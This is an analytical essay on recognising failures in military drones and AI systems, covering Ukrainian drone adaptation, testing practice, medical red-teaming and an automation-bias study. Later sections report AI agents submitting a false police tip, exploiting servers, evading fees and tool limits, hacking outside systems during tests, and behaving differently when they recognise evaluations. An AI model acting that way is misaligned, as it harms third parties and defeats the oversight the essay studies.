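Ukraine is the main example of Kreps's fourth route, updates during war. Its Delta system, which combines information from drones, satellites and other sensors, began as an official programme with NATO sponsorship. Since the full-scale invasion, its developers have changed the system while units were using it, and updates arrive in days instead of months.

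Soldiers and drone developers communicate just as directly. Some drone battalions have their own workshops, and engineers who joined the army tell start-ups exactly what they need, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Innovation Imperative* (2025). Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve an uncrewed system, but Steckler reports that it can now take as little as two weeks.

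Russian forces, for example, learned to jam the radio link between pilot and drone, and pilots easily noticed the failure because their screens went blank. One solution was to connect the drone to its pilot with a long fibre-optic cable, which jamming cannot affect. Another was software that keeps the drone flying towards a target the pilot has already chosen. Steckler cites a 2025 estimate by a Washington think tank that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, though the strikes were still imprecise. Even in Ukraine, some senior leaders at first resisted both small piloted drones and the fibre-optic kind because they seemed crude, but demand from the front overcame this resistance.

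Ukraine's forces also have far more trials to learn from than any peacetime army. They use about 9,000 drones a day. If all of these drones shared a fault that appeared once in 10,000 flights, the chance of it occurring at least once on any given day would be 59 percent, compared with about 1 percent in a hundred test flights.

Recognizing such a fault would still be very hard. Most attack drones never come back, so nobody can take them apart. When the picture disappears, the pilot may suspect a jammer, a Russian bullet or their own mistake, and usually launches another drone. Soldiers in battle tend to notice frequent and serious failures, but a rare software fault could go unnoticed for months among so many losses.

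Ukrainian soldiers can also abandon a bad product. One told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." This is sensible when a drone costs a few hundred dollars and there are dozens of alternatives, but it doesn't fix the product unless the manufacturer learns why the soldiers stopped. Nor would this approach work for a missile-defence system that an army can buy only once.

Ukrainians have also helped to find American weaknesses. The Journal reported that Ukrainian drone pilots defeated a US armoured brigade in an exercise in Germany earlier in 2026. The pilots had learned what works against tanks by fighting a real enemy, and few Americans playing the enemy in an exercise could match that experience.

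### The case against leaving it to units

Kreps is wary of unofficial adoption. During an exercise in the Pacific, an American soldier thought of using a reconnaissance drone to find targets for an attack drone. It worked, but nobody was jamming either aircraft. Ukrainian soldiers coordinated operations through WhatsApp and Telegram because the apps were easy to use. Encryption hid the content of many messages, but not who was communicating with whom or when. In September 2024 Ukraine's government banned Telegram on official devices, warning that Russia could use it to track movements and adjust missile strikes. Soldiers had every reason to be satisfied with the app because it delivered their messages, and only the enemy and specialists who understood what it revealed could see the failure.

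Poor record-keeping is another weakness. If a unit uses an AI tool that keeps no log, commanders cannot later work out why the tool recommended a target. Kreps wants every AI-assisted recommendation logged with the time, the model version and the supporting evidence. She also proposes giving several units identical data in an exercise and comparing what they do. This would reveal differences that no unit could discover on its own, such as one unit firing on the software's recommendation while another waits for a person to check it.

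What soldiers learn can also be lost when their unit disbands. The scouts who worked out how many batteries to carry at Fort Irwin belonged to the 4th Squadron, 10th Cavalry Regiment, which held its final formation about a week later because the Army is reducing its cavalry. An Army spokesman said that observers had recorded the scouts' lessons and would include them in official reports. Those reports can preserve the number of batteries, but they are less likely to preserve the scouts' practical knowledge of when to carry more or fewer.

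In *The Innovation Imperative*, Matthew Revels and Eric Uribe, two US Army officers, conclude that bottom-up change does not last without senior direction. They argue that Ukraine's units adapt quickly but its army fails to standardize the changes, so some formations still fight by outdated methods. They also doubt that American units could copy the Ukrainian model. Ukraine's conscripts are about 40 on average, and many have years of technical work experience, while the average American service member is 28. Revels and Uribe would send civilian engineers to the front to supply the missing experience.

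Direction from senior leaders has also gone badly wrong. In the 1950s the US Army expected small nuclear weapons to decide the next war, so it broke up its traditional regiments to form "Pentomic" divisions, each with five battle groups that could spread out to survive a nuclear strike. According to Plummer (2025), in *The Case for Caution*, the battle groups were too small for a long fight, and their command posts were too scattered to direct them. The episode lasted nearly a decade and left the Army less ready for the wars it had to fight.

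The Pentomic divisions do not refute Revels and Uribe, because an order from the top may be necessary for lasting change without ensuring that the change is good. Plummer advises letting operators experiment with AI systems before the Pentagon commits to buying them or reorganizing around them, so that failures come out while they still do little damage. He also wants independent testers to try to break any system that will help select or attack targets.

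### Testing as a bottleneck

Steckler counts testing among eight bottlenecks that slow the American military's adoption of AI, along with culture, bureaucracy and a lack of factories. Testing accounts for 21 percent of development costs for aeroplanes and 15 percent for guided weapons, according to a RAND report he cites. It can also take years. One version of the Navy's Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, first flew in 2013, a year after the Navy ordered it for an urgent need, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019. Accidents grounded it the following year, and in 2024 the Navy decided to give it up.

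He still wants to modernize testing, not remove it. His example is THAAD, a missile-defence system that now protects American forces in the Middle East. It failed test after test from 1995, and its manufacturer told Congress that rushed development and poor quality control were to blame. The Army first fielded it in 2008. Without the tests, soldiers would have received the faulty version.

Steckler recommends matching the testing to the system. Cheap drones with a narrow job may need only trials by the soldiers who will use them. More complex systems need specialists who try to fool the sensors and corrupt the training data, and ranges where units can crash drones routinely. He thinks the recent cuts to the Pentagon's independent test office make this harder.

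However, the amount of testing a drone gets should depend less on its price than on what it can do without a person's approval. If a pilot steers a $500 drone into a tree, the army loses $500. A cheap AI module can let the same drone choose its own targets, and it can then kill a friendly soldier. By this standard, soldiers' trials were a reasonable way to find the faults at Fort Irwin, where people made the decisions, but they would be much less adequate for a swarm that picked its own targets.

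Steckler also recommends an anonymous channel for soldiers to report failing equipment without risking their careers. It would cost very little compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars the Army spent pairing Apaches with a drone that Apache crews were leaving behind.

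## Language models and AI agents: what users can and cannot discover

A drone that overheats has to land, so its pilot knows that something is wrong. But a user may be satisfied with an AI system's work even when it has failed. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can give a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. An AI agent, which combines a language model with tools such as a web browser, can complete a task in a way its user would have forbidden.

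### What carries over from older weapons

Someone still has to recognize an AI failure, and someone with authority has to correct it. Testing has changed more, because a developer can update a language model every few weeks. If each update has a 5 percent chance of adding a serious fault, the chance that at least one of ten updates does so is about 40 percent (1 − 0.95^10). A thorough test of last year's version is therefore weak evidence about this year's version.

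Users are also less able to make repairs. Mechanics at Da Nang could rewire a Phantom to carry a gun pod, but a nurse or a soldier can't retrain a language model. Users can reword the request, check the answer or stop using the tool.

When many people use identical copies of a model, a fault can occur many times a day even though each user rarely sees it. Suppose 50,000 people each send a model 20 requests a day, and it makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 requests. It will make about 100 such mistakes a day, but the average user will see one only once every 500 days and will probably think it was a fluke. Asking a colleague may not help, because the colleague's copy can make the same mistake. Somebody who can search all the requests has a far better chance of seeing the pattern.

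| Failure | Would a user notice? | What else could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The tool doesn't suit the job | Yes, usually within days | Watching people work |
| Confusing output | Yes | Watching people work |
| Obvious error | Yes | Almost any test |
| Plausible falsehood | Only by checking, or by already knowing the answer | Experts comparing answers with sources |
| Rare failure | Seldom | Pooled records from many users |
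| Same error in every copy | Not by asking someone who uses the same model | A different model, or evidence from outside AI |
| Behaviour that differs under test | Not from everyday use alone | Comparing test results with records of real use |

### Clinicians test medical chatbots

In the autumn of 2024 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office asked medical staff to look for faults in language models before the armed forces relied on them. Deliberately trying to make a system fail in this way is called *red teaming*. According to the Military Health System's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025), more than 200 people, including clinicians and health care analysts, compared three popular models on two tasks, summarizing clinical notes and advising patients as a chatbot. Defense One (2025) reports that the technology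 non-profit Humane Intelligence conducted the exercise.

The participants produced over 800 findings of possible vulnerabilities and biases, about four each. This total is hard to interpret because the Military Health System did not break it down by kind or seriousness, and nobody can calculate a failure rate without the number of prompts. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (2025) describes a smaller but better documented civilian exercise, in which 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals tried 376 different prompts. The civilian team sorted inappropriate answers into problems of safety, privacy, accuracy and bias. Six medically trained reviewers then went through the answers again, which helps to separate real faults from participants' misunderstandings.

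Balazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare*, report on a workshop where people with clinical and computing backgrounds looked for realistic prompts that led to harmful answers. They argue that clinicians can find faults that developers without medical training may not recognize. For example, a programmer may not notice that a dose is wrong.

But the clinicians were looking for errors, whereas a doctor at work asks for a summary to avoid reading the whole file. The doctor would have to read the file anyway to discover that the summary leaves out an allergy. The chance of recognition, *d*, is therefore probably much higher in a red-teaming exercise than on a busy ward.

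The Pentagon expected the exercise to shape its policies on generative AI and to produce benchmark datasets, which are fixed sets of test cases, for judging future products (CDO Magazine's *DoD Red-Teaming Pilot Identifies 800 AI Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025)). Such datasets would be a sensible way to combine operator experimentation with centralized testing, because a clinician would have to find a fault only once and testers could then check for it after every update. There is little public evidence of the results so far. In November 2025, *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) still referred to a study with over 800 findings on military medicine, apparently this one, as unpublished.

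### Cadets with an unreliable adviser

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) studied how readily future officers accept a machine's mistake by comparing 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The public group had also been to university and was about the same age, 22 on average.

Each person decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. They also varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still being tested.

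To measure automation bias, they used only the five easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the advice against the picture.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) | 3.9% (20 of 516) |
| Predicted share who follow the AI when it is wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

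The figures in the second row are about twice as high because they leave out the rounds in which the AI was right. They also adjust for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. The 95 percent confidence intervals are 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public and 4.4 to 12.1 percent for the cadets, so the difference is probably not due to chance.

It is less clear that West Point's training caused this difference, and Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove it did. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become much more common. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed it. The public also scored only 52 percent in the practice rounds, barely better than chance, while the cadets scored 77 percent. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores should remove some of this problem, but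 a low score may also mean that a person wasn't trying.

The figures for rejecting correct advice are even weaker because they count everyone who did not switch. Judging by the number of rounds included, they seem to count people who had nothing to change because their first answer already agreed with the AI.

Even a perfectly matched comparison would cover only a small part of the problem. The AI was wrong about half the time, and people would soon stop using a real tool that bad. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more errors of this kind when the automation is consistently accurate, as Patriot crews did after learning to trust their computer. The experiment also left out errors of omission, in which the machine gives no warning and the person does nothing. In the harder rounds, one feature of the aircraft was hidden and nobody could reliably check the advice, so those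 rounds could not be used to measure automation bias. Many real targeting decisions are probably more like these rounds.

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser had supposedly been extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when it had not. The public barely distinguished between the two. The cadets' response is sensible if the tests were good, but if central testing missed a fault, a favourable test report would make officers less likely to notice it themselves.

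### Testing the person and the machine together

The West Point figures matter because armed forces often rely on a person to catch the machine's errors. Suppose an AI is right with probability *A*, its user catches a fraction *r* of its errors, and the user wrongly overrules a fraction *w* of its correct answers. The share of final answers that are wrong is

(1 − *A*)(1 − *r*) + *A* × *w*

If users never overrule a correct answer, an AI that is right 95 percent of the time leaves 4 percent of answers wrong when its user catches a fifth of its errors. An AI that is right 90 percent of the time leaves only 2 percent wrong when its user catches four fifths. Someone who tested only the software would choose the first AI, even though the second produces fewer wrong answers once the user has checked them. *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024)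 makes this point with the same two accuracy rates, and says that testers generally do not check whether people actually correct the machine.

Such tests are hard to run on a useful scale. Helmer and colleagues note that AI usually needs a very large number of test cases, whereas a trial with people might get tens of participants at best. If 30 people each work through 20 cases, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 cases has about a 6 percent chance of appearing. Simulated users could provide more cases, but nobody has a validated way of simulating how people react to an AI's advice. Trials with users are therefore useful for finding out whether a tool suits the job and for estimating *r* and *w* for common errors, but they can't show that a rare error is absent.

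### The false tip in Philadelphia

An AI agent may act with no user watching. On 18 July 2026, an automated test by the AI company Anthropic sent a false tip about a murder to the police in Philadelphia. The company had set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page, on a police site about unsolved killings, had a form for witnesses. The model filled it in, claiming to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page described no suspect.

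The instructions forbade the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Anthropic acknowledged in its report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), that they did not rule out submitting forms. The people who wrote the instructions had not thought of a false witness statement, though a person would probably have understood not to submit one.

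Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the police on 7 October and published its report two days later. The police then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and said the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it was "unacceptable". The tip had never reached them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

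Anybody who read the log would have recognized this failure, but for ten weeks nobody did. The Mark 14's depth recorder had given Newport wrong data for years, while Anthropic had an accurate record from the first day. Recording everything an agent does is of little use unless a person or program checks the record for problems.

### Failures that finish the job

The tip was one of several incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude models also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on someone else's server, and reached data that required an access token or a fee. In other cases they used link-shortening services to get around limits on their tool for opening web pages. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the incidents had minimal real-world impact.

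Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that the model works around a restriction that keeps it from completing a task as given. Users have difficulty discovering persistence because the task succeeds. Operators in earlier cases noticed quickly when a torpedo left its target afloat or a drone's picture went blank. Someone who asks an agent for a set of figures and receives the right ones has no such signal, even if the agent got them by avoiding a fee. The incidents came from everyday internal use as well as from tests, and Anthropic's staff know these models better than most users do. Yet the company found the problems in a review of model activity that it had begun in July, according to the Ukrainian news article *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026).

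That summer Anthropic had also discovered more serious incidents, in which Claude models broke into outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left them connected. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the models included Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model.

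The search for these incidents shows how much work it can take to recognize AI failures. Anthropic first had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did), and it found three incidents. This search left out a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff came across them in August while preparing material for METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI, and found a fourth incident, from January. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an initial scan picked out 9.2 million of these for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

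No team of people could have read 9.2 million transcripts in a few weeks, so using a model was reasonable. But a model reviewing transcripts from closely related models could miss the same things they do. The four known incidents are a limited check on this, because a review that caught only half of all such incidents would still have about a 6 percent chance (0.5^4) of finding all four. Having people read a random sample of the transcripts that Claude passed as harmless would be a useful further check.

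Anthropic had switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations by the time it published the October report, and planned to keep it off until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. NORAD had similarly moved its testing to a separate site after a test on its live computers sent out a false warning of a Soviet attack. A separate test site protects outsiders, but it raises a problem for AI agents that NORAD did not face, because an agent may behave differently if it detects that it is using a less realistic copy of the web.

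### When a model recognizes a test

Test scenarios often contain clues that they are tests, such as invented company names, unusually neat files, or a conveniently placed temptation. Researchers call it *evaluation awareness* when a model treats the situation as a test in its answers or written reasoning. The model may have learned in training that different behaviour is appropriate in situations that look like tests, which need not involve any intent to deceive.

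Its effect on the results is easy to calculate. Let *p* be the failure rate in real use, and *a* the share of test runs in which the model recognizes the test. If it never fails in those runs and behaves normally in the rest, testers will measure a failure rate of

(1 − *a*) × *p*

If *p* is 0.01 and the model recognizes nine tests in ten, the measured rate is 0.001. The chance of seeing at least one failure in a hundred runs drops from 63 percent to about 10 percent. If the model recognizes every test, testers will see no failures no matter how many runs they do. The crews in the Aegis tests had a similar advantage, because they could tell when an attack was about to start.

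Comparisons between versions also become unreliable. If *a* rises from 0.5 in one version to 0.8 in the next, the measured failure rate falls by 60 percent even though users are no safer.

If a developer reports that a new model took fewer improper actions in simulated tasks, it should also report how often the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested. Without that figure, nobody can tell how much of the improvement might come from the model recognizing the simulation. The count may still be too low, because a model could respond to clues in a test without mentioning them in its reasoning.

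Recognizing a test does not explain every difference between tests and real use. Claude attacked cybersecurity targets that it had been told were simulated. To check whether this excused the attacks, Anthropic changed a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real. Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm.

### Agents in military command

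In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents intended to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present options to commanders, and promised to test it rigorously. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines what rigorous testing can mean for such systems.

Richard and colleagues start from the *assurance case*, which has three parts: a claim about what must be true for the system to be acceptable, evidence from tests, and an argument for why the test results should hold in the field. They think the argument is the weak part for agents. A programme can run every required test and record every result, and still have little reason to expect the same behaviour in use.

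Agent failures are hard to find before deployment partly because agents work in long chains of steps. If each step goes right 99 percent of the time and errors are independent, a chain of 100 steps has only a 37 percent chance of containing no error. This figure is a rough guide, because an agent may correct an error or build on it. Agents also choose their own sources and tools while running, and may bring in other agents that nobody tested. An agent that keeps a memory changes from week to week even if its developer does not update it.

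Richard and colleagues therefore recommend replacing a broad claim, such as "this system is safe for command", with narrower ones that testers could support:

- **A bounded mission.** The claim applies only to stated tasks and conditions.
- **Judging the whole path.** Testers check the steps an agent took as well as its final answer. This would expose an agent that got the right figures by avoiding a fee.
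- **Limits enforced by software.** A program that blocks form submissions, for instance, does not depend on how a model interprets the word "destructive".
- **Measured variation.** Testers repeat the same task many times. Three hundred runs without a failure would support a claim that the failure rate is below about 1 percent, as long as the agent has not changed in the meantime.

Some evidence can come only from use, so they also want monitoring in the field, an expiry date for test results, and a named person responsible for whatever remains uncertain. Similarly, under SUBSAFE, a submarine's certification can lapse after a repair.

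The proposals are sensible, but the evidence behind them is indirect. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices, interviewed experts and worked through five imagined command scenarios. This work shows that established methods assume a system that stays the same and has known limits, but not that narrower claims would have prevented any particular failure. They also say that their approach depends on methods maturing. They raise the question of whether people can supervise such agents but leave it for later research, partly because operators can only learn how far to trust a system once somebody has measured its normal performance. That question is probably the most urgent one for an officer who has to approve an agent's recommendation in a minute.

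### Data, judgement and war

Jon Lindsay is sceptical for a deeper reason. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, he argues that commercial AI works well because of the institutions around it. AI makes prediction easier, but people still have to supply good data, decide what to predict and decide how to act on the result. Companies have succeeded where they could define a task narrowly and collect many representative examples. War is rare and chaotic, and the enemy tries to make past data misleading.

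He draws on David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from an advisory panel on President Reagan's planned defence against nuclear missiles. Parnas objected that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before the one war in which it had to work. He also observed that military software usually became reliable only after repairs in the field. The armed forces flew programmers to ships by helicopter, and computer trucks in Vietnam had notes on their walls about how to fix faults. A nuclear war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

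Events have since contradicted some of Lindsay's scepticism. He joked that war "at machine speed" would always be ten years away, but Maven has since helped the US military strike thousands of targets in Iran within weeks. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Ukraine's drone units also generate new data every day, so AI does not always lack wartime examples to learn from.

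However, speed does not show accuracy, and Lindsay's argument is stronger on what it takes to learn whether an AI was right. The clinicians could find faults because they knew what a good answer looked like and had time to write down what they found. A unit that strikes a building on an AI's recommendation may never learn who was inside. Keeping the recommendation and its supporting evidence, as Kreps proposes, would let investigators review them later, but they would still need a source other than the AI, such as a witness or access to the site, to check whether the recommendation was right.
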